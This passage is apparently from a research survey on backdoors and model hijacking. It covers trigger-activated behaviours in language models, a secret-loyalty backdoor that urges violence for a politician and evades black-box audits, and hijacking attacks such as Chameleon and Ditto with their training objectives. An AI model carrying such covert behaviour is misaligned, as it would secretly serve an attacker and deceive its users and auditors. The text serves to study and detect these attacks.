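Because a language model produces text, an attacker can plant a way of responding instead of a single answer. In other experiments by Souly and colleagues, a trigger made a model switch from English to German or comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies a model that switches from English to French after a nine-token Latin phrase. Each time, the trigger selects the behaviour, but the text still depends on the prompt. A label function c(y) is too narrow here because there is no list of labels. It makes more sense to write c(x), a rule applied to the whole input.

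*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a simple example. A user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito. The model normally answers Lima, but if the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:", it agrees with the user. The trigger is a fixed phrase, and the planted behaviour, or payload, is to repeat whatever wrong answer the user suggests. Because that answer varies, a tester looking for a particular one would miss the backdoor.

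Fendley and colleagues reviewed 65 papers on poisoning language models and classified triggers and behaviours separately. A "concrete" trigger is a fixed change to the text, such as inserting "cf", while a "meta" trigger is a property of the text, such as an unusual sentence structure. Similarly, producing a particular label or word is a concrete behaviour, while writing something insulting is a "meta-task". One attack in the review plants a "virtual prompt", so that when the backdoor is active, the model responds as if the user had added an instruction such as "describe Joe Biden negatively".

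These behaviours are harder to score than labels, so Fendley and colleagues let the success of a single response be any number between 0 and 1, such as a toxicity rating. An attack success rate of 60% could then mean that six in ten responses were fully toxic or that all of them were moderately toxic.

### Secret loyalties

A backdoor with a broad enough trigger and behaviour becomes what researchers call a secret loyalty, in which a model covertly advances the interests of a particular person or group, called the principal. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three language models to favour one politician. When a user expresses extreme views that would benefit the politician if acted on, the models encourage the user to act on them, even violently. In other conversations, they behave like normal assistants.

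The training data contained about 60,000 conversations. Some showed the loyal behaviour, and others showed the model refusing when the user's views were not extreme or when they favoured a different politician. These refusals serve the same purpose as the cover images of Tang and colleagues. In new conversations, the models showed the loyalty about 70% of the time when the condition was met, at most 2.5% of the time when it was not, and at most 1% of the time when the conversation was about another politician. A model trained without the refusals wrongly showed the loyalty in 22% and 19% of the last two types of conversation, respectively.

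For comparison, Lamerton and Roger trained a simple backdoor: a fixed sentence about a sunset made the model declare its love for the politician. It worked every time after fewer than 900 training examples. They attribute the difference to the complexity of the loyal behaviour, but the loyalty also has a much more complex trigger, and the comparison cannot show how much each contributes. The simple backdoor was not very precise at that stage either. After about 1,000 examples, the model also declared its love for 21% of inputs without the trigger, and this fell to 1% only after 16,000 examples.

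Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe an extreme case in which models scheme for an attacker in all kinds of situations and need no specific trigger. They judged that models at the time lacked the situational awareness and agency to do this but might soon have them. Comparing answers with and without a trigger would not expose such a model, and "backdoor" may no longer be the right word for it.

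### Testing a suspected trigger

To check an image classifier, the tester adds the suspected trigger to images from every class and to some that belong to no class, then records the predictions for each class separately. If nearly all the predictions are the same, the output depends on the trigger alone and the backdoor is all-to-one. If they vary with what the image shows, the output also depends on the content.

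Separate records for each class are essential because different backdoors can produce the same total. In the white-square test on the 9,000 photographs without airplanes, an all-to-one backdoor would give close to 9,000 "airplane" answers. A source-specific backdoor for trucks would give about 1,000, or 11%. An all-to-all backdoor would also give about 1,000, because trucks are last in the list and their next class is the first one, "airplane". A tester who looked only at the total and expected a rate near 100% might dismiss both. In the records for each class, the source-specific backdoor changes only the answers for trucks, while the all-to-all backdoor shifts the answers for every class to the next class in the list.

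The tester also needs a comparison, because a visible mark can confuse a model that nobody has attacked. The yellow square lowered the accuracy of Gu and colleagues' clean traffic-sign model from 90.0% to 82.0%. Souly and colleagues tested phrases that resemble the trigger and counted how often the model behaved normally. If similar marks or phrases have the same effect as the trigger, the model may be easy to confuse, or the backdoor may be imprecise.

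For a language model, the tester adds the trigger to different prompts and looks for a rule that connects the answers. Gibberish after every prompt depends only on the trigger, but a German reply to an English question depends on the question too. An output that depends on both the trigger and the prompt is not in itself a sign of hijacking, though some backdoors do switch a model to another task.

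A model may still have a backdoor even if a suspected trigger appears to do nothing. The tester may have left out the only class the trigger works on, or copied a trigger that works on only one image. The test also requires a suspected trigger, and finding an unknown one is a separate problem. Even knowing a broad trigger may not be enough to expose the backdoor. Lamerton and Roger audited models using prompts based on knowledge of the activation condition but not of the politician, and none of their five fixed prompting techniques revealed the loyalty. The same models showed it in about 70% of conversations built like the training data, so the audit prompts were probably too different from what the models had learned to respond to.

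## Checking for a second task: model hijacking

The owner's test set measures only the original task, so a good score on it does not rule out hijacking. Adding a suspected trigger to the owner's test inputs may also reveal nothing, because the hijacker's inputs can be of a completely different kind. A tester therefore has to guess the second task, and can use the hijacker's motives to narrow the possibilities.

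### Why hijack a model

Salem and colleagues give two motives for hijacking a model. The first is to make the owner answerable for an illegal or unethical service. In their examples, a harmless image classifier ends up recognising faces in pornographic films or sorting people by sexuality, and the owner may be blamed because the model runs under the owner's name. The second is to compute at the owner's expense, which they call parasitic computing. A hijacker who uses a free public model does not have to train one or, more importantly, pay to keep it online. They quote Google's prices for hosting a model in Europe, $0.11 to $2.44 an hour, which comes to about $960 to $21,000 a year for a model that is always online.

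*Two-in-One* combines the two motives. Its adversary hijacks a public translation model to grade how toxic a text is, then runs a public competition on it, so that the owner pays for the computing and takes the blame. *CAMH* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adds a case in which the attacker trains a useful model with a hidden second task and uploads it to a model-sharing site. If a company puts the model online, the attacker can query it.

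Saving money is the weaker motive. In most of these attacks, the hijacker has to run another neural network to disguise every query, which costs money. The small classifiers in the experiments are also cheap to host.

Framing the owner has a different problem, which is that a hijacked CIFAR-10 classifier outputs only words such as "cat" and "truck". To show that the model does anything else, an accuser would have to reveal the private label mapping, and usually the disguising network too, which would also incriminate the hijacker. The papers support both motives with hypothetical cases only. *Vera Verto* points out that framing someone does not require high accuracy, since one successful query might be enough. A hijack with a low attack success rate may therefore still be harmful.

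### The attack step by step

Salem and colleagues describe the attack in this order:

1. The hijacker assigns each label of the hijacking task to one of the owner's labels. They pair the labels by number, whatever the labels mean. Each hijacking label needs a partner of its own, so the hijacking task normally cannot have more labels than the original task.
2. The hijacker adds samples of the hijacking task to the owner's training data, each under its assigned label, and waits for the owner to train the model.
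3. Once the model is in use, the hijacker submits a new sample and receives one of the owner's labels.
4. The hijacker looks up which hijacking label belongs to that answer.

Let x be a hijacking sample with true label y, m the label mapping and C the disguise. The hijacker wants the finished classifier f to satisfy

$$f(C(x)) = m(y), \qquad \text{so that} \qquad y = m^{-1}(f(C(x))).$$

For comparison, Salem and colleagues test an attack without the disguise, like the one in the running example. They call it the naive attack.

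They set four requirements for a successful hijack. The model has to do its original task about as well as a clean model, or better, and classify the disguised samples correctly for the hijacking task. The attack also has to stay hidden, so the poisoned samples have to look like the owner's data, and the model has to classify undisguised hijacking samples more or less at random.

Because of that last requirement, a tester can guess the second task correctly and still find nothing. Someone who suspects that the model secretly reads digits and submits ordinary ones will get meaningless answers, because the second task only works on digits disguised in the right way.

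The concealment requirements describe a good attack, but an attack can hijack a model without meeting them. Salem and colleagues consider a model hijacked when an adversary can use it for a task of their own, and the naive attack achieves that. A reader can judge whether a paper shows hijacking from the model's scores on both tasks.

### How the disguise works

The network that disguises the samples is called the Camouflager. One part of it encodes a hijacking sample $x_h$, such as a digit, and another encodes an image $x_o$ that resembles the owner's data, such as a photograph of a ship. A decoder combines the two codes into a camouflaged image $x_c$. In the basic version, the Chameleon attack, the hijacker trains the Camouflager to minimise

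$$\|x_c - x_o\| + \|F(x_c) - F(x_h)\|.$$

The bars stand for the sum of absolute differences, and F gives an image's features from the second-to-last layer of MobileNetV2, a publicly available network. The first term, the visual loss, falls as the generated image's pixels get closer to the ship's, and the second, the semantic loss, falls as its features get closer to the digit's.

*Poison Frogs!* combines the same two aims, but it optimises each poison image separately against a known network. A hijacker trains the Camouflager once, without access to the victim's model, and uses it for all the poisoned samples and all later queries.

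The basic version works less well when the two kinds of image are both complex and resemble each other. For such cases, Salem and colleagues designed the Adverse Chameleon attack, which subtracts a third term:

$$\|x_c - x_o\| + \|F(x_c) - F(x_h)\| - \|F(x_c) - F(x_o)\|.$$

The new term rewards camouflaged images whose internal representations are far from those of the photographs they imitate. Without this term, the victim's model may have difficulty distinguishing camouflaged images from ordinary ones.

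The disguise is imperfect. The average distance from a camouflaged digit to the nearest CIFAR-10 photograph was 0.51, compared with 0.93 for a plain digit. This is a reduction of 45%, not about 82% as the paper states. Camouflaged images also have visible artefacts, and according to *Vera Verto*, the digits can still be seen in them.

The labels may be an even clearer sign. The Camouflager pairs digits and photographs at random, so an image that looks like a ship may have the label "cat" because it hides a 3. Only about one in ten camouflaged images would have a label that matches its appearance. Someone inspecting the training set would find thousands of slightly blemished photographs with wrong labels, which is also what data from an availability attack looks like. *Vera Verto* acknowledges the problem and suggests imitating photographs that a classifier confidently gets wrong, because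 people also find those hard to label.

### Results of the Chameleon attacks

Salem and colleagues used handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They turned CelebA into an eight-class task by combining three yes-or-no attributes: heavy makeup, a slightly open mouth and a smile. In the main experiments, they added 40,000 hijacking samples to the owner's training data. They used the basic attack for digits and the Adverse Chameleon attack for the other two dataset pairs.

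| Original task | Hijacking task | Clean model's utility | Hijacked model's utility | Success of naive attack | Success with camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Digits | 89.7% | 89.2% | 99.5% | 99% |
| CelebA | Digits | 80.4% | 81.6% | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 89.7% | 85.9% | 80.0% | 73.7% |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 80.4% | 84.2% | 86.8% | 56.8% or 58.6% |

With digits as the hijacking task, the CIFAR-10 model lost 0.5 percentage points of utility, a drop small enough to be due to chance on a test set of 10,000 photographs. The same model classified about 10% of undisguised digits correctly, which is no better than guessing, so it meets the last requirement. The table's 99.5% for the naive attack comes from a different model, which was trained on undisguised digits.

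The hijacked CelebA models were more accurate than the clean one at their original task. Salem and colleagues think the extra data had a regularising effect, keeping the models from fitting their training images too closely. An owner who saw accuracy rise after adding outside data would have little reason to suspect an attack.

Hijacking a CIFAR-10 model with CelebA lowered its utility by 3.8 points. The paper calls this loss negligible, but it is about ten times the standard error for 10,000 test images, so an owner with a clean model for comparison could notice it. The attack's 73.7% success rate is just 6.7 points below the 80.4% that a clean model trained only on CelebA scored.

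The attack also worked on two other kinds of network, with success rates above 99% for digits and 70% for CelebA. Camouflagers made for CIFAR-10 could be reused against a classifier with 100 classes, with success rates of 99.5% for digits and 76.3% for CelebA. The choice of feature extractor, F, mattered more. When Salem and colleagues replaced MobileNetV2 with a faster network, success fell to 80.7% for digits and 60.5% for CelebA.

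### Two inconsistencies in the paper

The last row of the table has two success rates because the paper gives 58.6% in the introduction and 56.8% in the evaluation for what appears to be the same result. Someone probably transposed two digits, and the text does not show which number is right. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion.

The other inconsistency could mislead a reader more seriously. The introduction and conclusion give 73.7% as the success rate for hijacking a CIFAR-10 model with CelebA, but the detailed results in section 4.4 give that figure for hijacking a CelebA model with CIFAR-10. The version that Salem and colleagues published at NDSS has both inconsistencies.

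The introduction and conclusion are almost certainly right. If the detailed results were correct, a CIFAR-10 model hijacked by the naive attack would classify CelebA faces with 86.8% accuracy, well above the 80.4% of a clean model trained only for that task. The opening of section 4.4 also implies a naive success rate of 80.0% for CelebA in a CIFAR-10 model, which matches the introduction. The table above therefore uses the introduction's pairing.

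### Hiding a class in a translation

A translation model outputs sentences, so a hijacker who wants to use it as a classifier has no labels to reuse. *Two-in-One* describes an attack called Ditto, which solves this by hiding the class in the choice of words. A hijacker might use Ditto to make an English-to-German translator classify film reviews as positive or negative.

The hijacker first has a public service such as Google Translate turn English reviews into German. The hijacker then divides the 232 German stopwords, very common words such as articles and prepositions, into two sets of 116, one for "positive" and one for "negative". Next, a language model that fills in blanks suggests places where a word from the right set could replace another word or be inserted. The attack scores each candidate translation y by

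$$S = \text{sim}(y, y_0) + \frac{\text{number of words from the chosen set}}{\text{length of } y},$$

where $y_0$ is the original translation and sim measures how similar the two are in meaning. The first term preserves the meaning and the second strengthens the signal. The attack keeps the candidate with the highest score and repeats the process, five times for short film reviews and up to 25 times for long ones.

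The poisoned data consists of unmodified English sentences paired with these altered translations. Once the owner has trained the model on it, the hijacker submits an unmodified English review and counts the stopwords from each set in the German output, giving rare words more weight than common ones. The set with the higher total gives the class.

The victim in the main experiments was BART, a pre-trained text model, fine-tuned on 4.5 million pairs of English and German sentences. Ditto correctly classified 84.63% of short film reviews (SST-2, two classes) and 93.30% of news articles (AGnews, four classes), compared with 94.38% and 95.10% for the same kind of model trained directly for those tasks. On tweets, which had three classes, Ditto scored only 55.34%, compared with 69.14% for direct training. Translation quality on ordinary test sentences barely changed. Ditto also hijacked a summarisation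 model, with success rates of 89.68% on short film reviews and 92.66% on long ones.

Embedding the hidden signal takes a lot of editing. In the main film-review experiment, the attack altered about 55% of the words in the poisoned translations. In an English example from the summarisation experiment, "his future wife, who becomes his slave" became "his then wife, whom becomes an slave". *Two-in-One* argues that such errors are common in web data anyway. With only one round of editing, the attack altered 25% of the words, but its success rate was 53%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

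Ditto also drops the requirement that undisguised samples should not work. This makes querying easy, since the hijacker needs no Camouflager, but the model responds to everyone in the same way, so an ordinary user who translates a film review will probably get the coded wording too.

The paper's table understates the share of poisoned data by a factor of 100. It lists 63,450 poisoned samples, added to about 4.5 million clean ones, as 0.0139% of the data, but the correct share is about 1.4%. Dividing 63,450 by the number of clean samples gives 0.0139, so the table seems to show a fraction with a percent sign after it. The text repeats the error, stating that the attack poisoned less than 0.02% of the training data. It also states that hijacking one model with three tasks at once took less than 1%, but the paper's own counts give about 4.8%.

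### Text tasks in image classifiers

*Vera Verto* hijacks image classifiers to classify text. The hijacker's samples are Yelp reviews with one to five stars, or Chinese news articles from Sogou on five topics. A network called the Blender hides each text in an image. In one example, an angry one-star review of a dentist becomes a picture that resembles CIFAR-10 photographs and is labeled "airplane".

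The Blender first passes the text through BERT, a language model that the hijacker has fine-tuned on the hijacking task. It then combines BERT's encoding of the text with an ordinary picture, called the container image. As in the Chameleon attack, one loss makes the blended image look like the container image, and another keeps its features close to those of the hidden text. To use the hijacked classifier, the hijacker blends a new text into a picture, submits it and maps the predicted label back to a star rating or topic.

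The experiments used 100 container images and 5,000 texts per attack. The victim models classified handwritten digits, photographs from CIFAR-10, or photographs from STL-10, which has fewer but larger images.

| Original task | Clean training images | Share of poison | Success on Yelp | Success on Sogou |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 60,000 | 8% | 65% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 9% | 68% | 94% |
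| STL-10 | 5,000 | 50% | 65% | 95% |

Utility fell by less than two points in every case. The Yelp results are low because predicting the exact number of stars from a review is hard. They are within four points of a text classifier that *Vera Verto* trained on the full Yelp dataset for comparison.

It is less clear how much of the second task the victim performs. BERT processes the text before the image classifier receives anything, and a BERT model fine-tuned on star ratings can itself predict them. The classifier may only have to recognise which of five kinds of pattern the Blender has hidden in the picture. Two results fit this explanation. The attack succeeded far less often when the researchers skipped the fine-tuning, even with more poisoned samples. The attack also worked on a very simple network that scored only 53% on its original task. The researchers had expected it to fail there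 because they thought a hijack needed spare capacity.

A Blender trained on Yelp reviews, however, also worked for Sogou news, with 93% success, so the hijacker does not always need a Blender made for the hijacking task. The hijacker still has to run BERT, a much larger network than the classifiers under attack, for every query. That makes parasitic computing an unconvincing motive for this attack, although the model's owner could still be blamed for the hijacking task.

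### Hijacking through a distilled dataset

In March 2026, Shi and colleagues published an attack designed to use as few samples as possible. The adversary hides the second task in one of the small distilled datasets that some owners download to fine-tune a model.

A network called the Transporter first hides hijacking samples in ordinary-looking images, using a visual loss and a semantic loss, as in the Chameleon attack. The attack then cuts these images into patches, picks the most realistic patches and joins four of them into each new image. It gives the new images soft labels, which spread probability over several classes.

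In the final step, the adversary adjusts the small dataset so that training on it changes a model's parameters in much the same way as training on the full set of disguised images. If $\theta^*_t$ are the parameters after t steps on the full set and $\hat\theta$ those from training on the small one, the adversary minimises

$$\frac{\|\hat\theta_{t+i} - \theta^*_{t+g}\|^2}{\|\theta^*_t - \theta^*_{t+g}\|^2}.$$

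The numerator measures how far apart the two training runs end up. The denominator is the distance that training on the full set covers, so the result does not depend on how large the parameter changes are. Without this step, the success rate was much lower.

With 50 images per class, the success rate was above 96% on hijacking tasks with ten classes and above 64% on those with 100 classes. With 25 images per class, it was still above 84% for ten classes. A dataset prepared with one type of network also hijacked three others, with success rates of 95.5% to 97.9%.

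The hijacked models' utility was at most 1.52 points lower than a clean model's, but the clean model had also been trained on distilled data. In one experiment, a CIFAR-10 model hijacked with digits scored 67.84% on its original task, compared with almost 90% for the clean model that Salem and colleagues trained on all the photographs. An owner who uses a distilled dataset has already accepted a large loss of accuracy, which could make a further loss harder to notice.

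### How much poisoned data hijacking takes

A small number of poisoned samples is not the same as a low poisoning rate. Shi and colleagues needed only 500 images for a task with ten classes, but those images made up the victim's entire training set. When the victim mixed in real data, the attack kept working until the proportion of real data passed 70%, and then success fell sharply. Ditto is the opposite case, with tens of thousands of poisoned samples in a much larger dataset.

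| Attack | Poisoned samples | Share of training data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon, digits in CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 17% | 99% |
| Adverse Chameleon, CelebA in CIFAR-10 | 20,000 | 29% | 63.2% |
| Adverse Chameleon, CelebA in CIFAR-10 | 40,000 | 44% | 73.7% |
| Ditto, film reviews in a translator | 6,345 | 0.14% | 52.9% |
| Ditto, film reviews in a translator | 63,450 | 1.4% | 84.6% |
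| *Vera Verto*'s attack, Yelp in CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 9% | 68% |
| Distilled dataset, digits in CIFAR-10 | 500 | 100% | 98.8% |

A harder second task takes more data. For digits, Salem and colleagues got the same success rate with 10,000 samples, the smallest amount they tested, as with 40,000. For CelebA, halving the 40,000 samples lowered the success rate by 10.5 points, though it raised utility from 85.9% to 86.7%. With a tenth of its data, the Ditto attack did little better than guessing between the two classes in its task.

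The 17–44% in the Chameleon experiments is far more than most backdoors need. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* used 1–5% poison, and Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents, at most 0.0035% of the training text. A simple backdoor teaches the model a single association between a trigger and an output, whereas a hijacker has to teach it a whole task, with enough examples of every class for the model to handle new examples.

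But the poisoning rate doesn't reliably distinguish the two attacks. Ditto's corrected rate of 1.4% is within the usual range for backdoors, and Khan and Abusaqer's backdoors used up to 20%. The secret loyalty that Lamerton and Roger planted took about 60,000 conversations, almost as many samples as Ditto used. The amount of data an attack needs seems to depend mostly on how complicated the planted behaviour is.

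### What counts as a different task for a language model

An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier isn't meant to read digits, so finding one that can is good evidence of hijacking. But a general-purpose language model can already translate, summarise and judge film reviews when a user asks it to. Poisoning its training data to add one of these tasks would be pointless, because a hijacker who wants free computing can just type a request.

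None of the experiments above tests a model of this kind. The closest is *Two-in-One*'s attack on GPT-2, an early language model fine-tuned on news articles. Ditto classified only 67.48% of film reviews correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and the model's perplexity on ordinary text rose from 12.66 to 14.05. *Two-in-One* suggests that the attack is weaker here because a language model can continue a text in many ways, so its output is less likely to contain the coded words. GPT-2 was not trained to follow instructions, so the result is weak evidence about current assistants.

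In the other experiments, the tasks differ mainly in how the hijacker and the owner interpret the output. Sometimes the tasks are otherwise very similar. In one experiment, Shi and colleagues took 200 classes of photographs from a single collection and split them evenly between the original task and the hijacking task. Both tasks involve recognising objects in photographs, but the hijacker needs the private label mapping to understand the answers. A chatbot can answer in plain language, so a hijacker may not need a mapping.

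For a language model, whether the owner permits a task may matter more than whether the model can do it. Villa and colleagues use a similar standard for instruction hijacking, which succeeds when a prompt makes the model violate its safety guidelines. By this standard, a training-time attack would count as hijacking if poisoned data made the model provide a service its owner had forbidden. This fits the motive of getting the owner blamed, but it would also cover one of the attacks that Souly and colleagues call a backdoor, in which a trigger made a model comply with harmful requests. Some papers use "hijacking" even more loosely. In *PARASITE* (2025), it means using a malicious system prompt to get compromised answers to chosen questions, with no second task involved.

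A language model could also perform a permitted task in secret. Suppose a poisoned assistant translates letters correctly but signals through its choice of words whether the writer sounds angry. A clean assistant could also judge the writer's mood on request, but the poisoned one does it without being asked, and only the hijacker can read the result.

Comparing the model with a clean one helps in all these cases, provided the tester gives both the same inputs and decodes their outputs the same way. If a user openly asks for a film review to be classified, both models will do about equally well, so the poisoning has added nothing. If the user asks only for a letter to be translated, decoding the clean model's word choices with the hijacker's code should reveal little about the writer's mood, while decoding the poisoned model's will reveal a lot. A clean model should also refuse a forbidden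 request that the poisoned one carries out.

The same comparison is useful for classifiers, because a clean model may already partly separate the hijacker's classes. Salem and colleagues report how well their hijacked models classify camouflaged samples, but not how well a clean model classifies the same samples with the best possible label mapping. A clean model probably scores low on digits hidden in CIFAR-10 photographs, but it could score much higher when the two tasks are as similar as in the experiment with 200 classes of photographs.

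## Are backdoors a special case of hijacking?

Salem and colleagues describe a backdoor as a specific instance of hijacking in which the adversary's task is to give triggered inputs one particular label. They consider hijacking more general because the adversary's task can be completely different from the model's original one.

Later papers mostly accepted the claim that backdoors are a special case of hijacking without testing it. He et al. repeat it almost word for word, so their agreement adds little support. Li et al. accept it only "to some extent", because a hijacker's task is unrelated to the original one and, in their view, harder to achieve. Shi et al. instead stress that their attack, unlike a typical backdoor, needs no trigger and does not aim to cause misclassification.

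None of these papers derives the claim, but a derivation takes only a few lines.

### Both attacks in one notation

Let f be the finished classifier, Z the set of inputs on which the adversary wants the planted behaviour, and t the rule for the answer the adversary wants. Both adversaries then want

$$f(x) = y \ \text{ for ordinary inputs } x, \qquad f(z) = t(z) \ \text{ for inputs } z \text{ in } Z.$$

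For the white-square backdoor in the running example, Z contains photographs with a white square, and t(z) is always "airplane". For the digit reader, Z contains handwritten digits, disguised or not, and t(z) is the class that the label mapping m assigns to the digit.

The backdoor becomes a hijack if we treat the photographs with a white square as the hijacking dataset and give them all the same hijacking label, say "marked". The label mapping m then has a single entry, which pairs "marked" with "airplane", and the function B, which adds the square, replaces the disguise C. The hijacker's condition f(C(x)) = m(y) becomes f(B(x)) = "airplane", which is the backdoor attacker's condition. This also meets the rule that a hijacking task may not have more labels than the original, since the hijacking task has one label and the owner's task has ten.

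The derivation is correct, but it assumes that labelling everything "marked" counts as a task. The hijacker's last step is to look up the model's answer in the label mapping, and here the result is always "marked", which the hijacker knew before submitting the photograph. A program that ignored its input and printed "marked" would score 100%. Salem and colleagues consider a model hijacked when an adversary can use it to perform a task of their own, and it is hard to see how this task would be useful to anyone.

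The notation also leaves out who uses the model's output, so describing a backdoor as a one-label hijack keeps the conditions on the model but omits the reason for the attack. When a backdoored model mistakes a stop sign for a speed-limit sign, the attacker benefits because a car drives on, and the attacker doesn't need to see the output. A hijacker who wants free computing, however, must receive the output and decode it to benefit.

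Kiribuchi and colleagues say that all-to-all backdoors make it easier to evade defences that look for a single target label. Viewed as hijacking, such a backdoor is a real classification task with ten labels. But it is the owner's own task with the labels shifted by one, which is not what Salem and colleagues mean by a completely different task.

### Backdoors and the four requirements for a hijack

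Salem and colleagues' four requirements for a successful hijack are stricter than their informal definition. The white-square backdoor meets three of them fairly well.

| Requirement for a hijack | White-square backdoor |
|---|---|
| The model does its original task about as well as before | Met |
| The poisoned samples look like the owner's data | Largely met, since they are ordinary photographs with a small mark |
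| Disguised samples get the label the hijacker wants | Met, if adding the square counts as the disguise |
| Undisguised samples get more or less random answers | Not met, because they must get correct answers |

The fourth requirement makes sense when the hijacker's samples come from another dataset. The hijacked CIFAR-10 model did no better than guessing on undisguised digits, and a model hijacked with CelebA faces classified fewer than 20% of undisguised faces correctly. Guessing would score 12.5% if the eight CelebA classes were equally common, but they are not. For the backdoor, the undisguised version of a triggered truck is a photograph of a truck, so the first requirement, that the model classify it correctly, conflicts with the fourth, that the model answer randomly.

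This does not quite refute the claim, because Salem and colleagues explain "randomly" as significantly worse than on camouflaged samples. Under the attacker's rule that everything is an "airplane", a good backdoor scores close to 100% on trucks with the square and close to 0% on trucks without it. The backdoor therefore meets the requirement as they explain it, but not as it is literally worded. An attack can also hijack a model without meeting this requirement, as the naive attack does.

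A more important difference is whether the adversary's inputs have a correct label under the original task. In a backdoor attack, a truck with a white square in the corner is still a truck, so a model that labels it "airplane" has made a mistake. In a hijacking attack, a handwritten 3 belongs to none of the original task's ten object classes, so the hijacker can assign it "cat" or "ship" without contradicting anything the owner wants the model to learn.

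Camouflage makes this difference less clear. If the model labels a digit disguised as a ship "cat", the owner sees a ship and considers the label a mistake. An owner who compared the disguised images with the model's answers would see mostly misclassified photographs, even though Shi and colleagues are right that their attack does not aim at misclassification. In that respect, a camouflaged hijack looks more like a backdoor than the naive attack does.

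### A definition under which hijacking is a backdoor

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, reverse the relationship. They call a model backdoored if it performs a second, adversarial task on inputs that trigger it and the main task on all others. In the notation above, Z can be any set of triggering inputs and t any rule that uses the owner's labels. They point out that earlier work assumed only one label for triggered inputs.

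The digit reader fits this definition because its triggering inputs are digits, its second task is to tell them apart, and its answers come from the owner's list. Hijacking is therefore a kind of backdoor by this definition. The definition was available a year before Salem and colleagues introduced hijacking, but they do not cite the paper.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also built such models, though not by poisoning a dataset. Their attacker tampers with the part of the training code that computes the loss. For each batch of data, the altered code makes triggered copies, gives them the attacker's labels and returns a weighted sum of two losses,

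$$\ell = \alpha_0\,\ell_{\text{main}} + \alpha_1\,\ell_{\text{backdoor}}.$$

The attacker never sees the data or the model, so they cannot tune the weights on the losses by trial and error. Instead, the code computes the gradient of each loss, which is the direction of parameter change that alters the loss fastest. It then picks the non-negative weights, summing to 1, that make the combined gradient as short as possible. This keeps either task from dominating the other.

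| Original task | Trigger | Planted behaviour | Accuracy on original task, before and after | Accuracy on planted behaviour, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise 1,000 kinds of object | One pixel | Answer "hen" | 69.1%, 68.9% | 0%, 99% |
| Judge film reviews | The name "Ed Wood" | Answer "positive" | 91.4%, 91.3% | 53%, 98% |
| Read two-digit numbers | A pixel pattern | Add the digits | 95.8%, 96.0% | 10%, 95% |
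| Read two-digit numbers | Another pixel pattern | Multiply the digits | 95.8%, 96.0% | 1%, 95% |
| Count faces | One pixel | Identify four people | 87.3%, 86.9% | 4%, 62% |

The "hen" and "Ed Wood" attacks are backdoors even in the narrow sense, because every triggered input gets the same label. The other behaviours depend on what the image shows.

The face counter comes closest to hijacking. The original model answers with one of five labels, from "1" to "5 or more". Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov chose four people with more than 90 photographs each and assigned each person a different label, using the remaining label for photographs in which none of the four appears. When a particular pixel is turned off, the model is supposed to identify the person instead of counting faces. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov imagine an attacker who can see the model's public output, such as attendance figures, and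 uses it to find out who was there.

Counting accuracy fell by 0.4 percentage points, which is less than the standard error of about 0.7 points for the 2,444 test photographs. The 62% presumably refers to photographs of the four people, because a model that always answered "none of them" would be right about 98% of the time on the whole dataset. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov consider 62% high because they did not design the network for identification and their training data was very unbalanced. That accuracy is also well above the 20% expected from guessing among five labels.

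This attack meets Salem and colleagues' criteria for a hijack, except that it doesn't use poisoned data or disguised samples. The model still performs its original task, the second task is different, and the attacker needs a private label mapping to interpret the model's outputs. One of their own examples is turning a harmless classifier into a face recogniser.

The calculator, by contrast, is pointless as a way of getting free computing. Shown the number 73, the backdoored model answers 10 (7 + 3) if one trigger is present and 21 (7 × 3) if the other is. Anyone can work out both answers from 73, the number the original model was already trained to read. The attack makes more sense as fraud. In the cheque-cashing scenario that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov describe, the trigger would change the amount of the cheque. The calculator is a backdoor under their definition, but it can hardly be called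 a hijack.

### Definitions in other papers

Other authors also define backdoors broadly. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, say that a backdoored model learns both the main task and a sub-task chosen by the attacker, which it performs when the trigger is present. They add that the model may do so regardless of the input's content, which covers all-to-one backdoors without excluding more complicated ones. *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) uses an even broader definition, which includes any malicious modification of a network that gives an attacker "some notion of control" over its answers.

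The narrow definition is still in use. *BADTV* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies files of parameter changes that users download to add a skill to a model or remove one. The attacker wants the resulting model to classify clean images correctly and put every triggered image in one target class. This definition suits the paper's experiments, but if one side in an argument about whether backdoors include hijacking uses it and the other uses Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's, they will mean different things by "backdoor".

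### A second task with no trigger in the input

A model can also contain a second task that no input will activate. *On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks* (Guo, Wu and Weinberger, 2020) describes TrojanNet, a method for hiding one network in the parameters of another. The hidden network uses the same parameters as the visible one, but in a different order set by a secret key. Anyone with the key can rearrange the parameters and run the hidden network.

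Let h be the visible network and $h_\pi$ the same network after the rearrangement π. Guo and colleagues train both at once by minimising

$$L = L_{\text{public}}(h) + L_{\text{secret}}(h_\pi).$$

Every update to a parameter therefore has to suit its position in both networks. A standard image network was trained with a different parameter order for each of four tasks: two collections of object photographs, house numbers and German traffic signs. Its accuracy on each task was still at most 0.62 percentage points lower than that of a network trained on that task alone.

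Without the key, TrojanNet behaves like an ordinary classifier even on inputs from the secret task. The equation f(z) = t(z) does not hold for any set of triggering inputs, because a different function, $h_\pi$, performs the secret task. TrojanNet therefore doesn't fit a literal reading of Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's definition. They still list it among backdoored models that can switch tasks, but object that it requires an exceptionally powerful attacker, whose code must change the parameters while the model is running.

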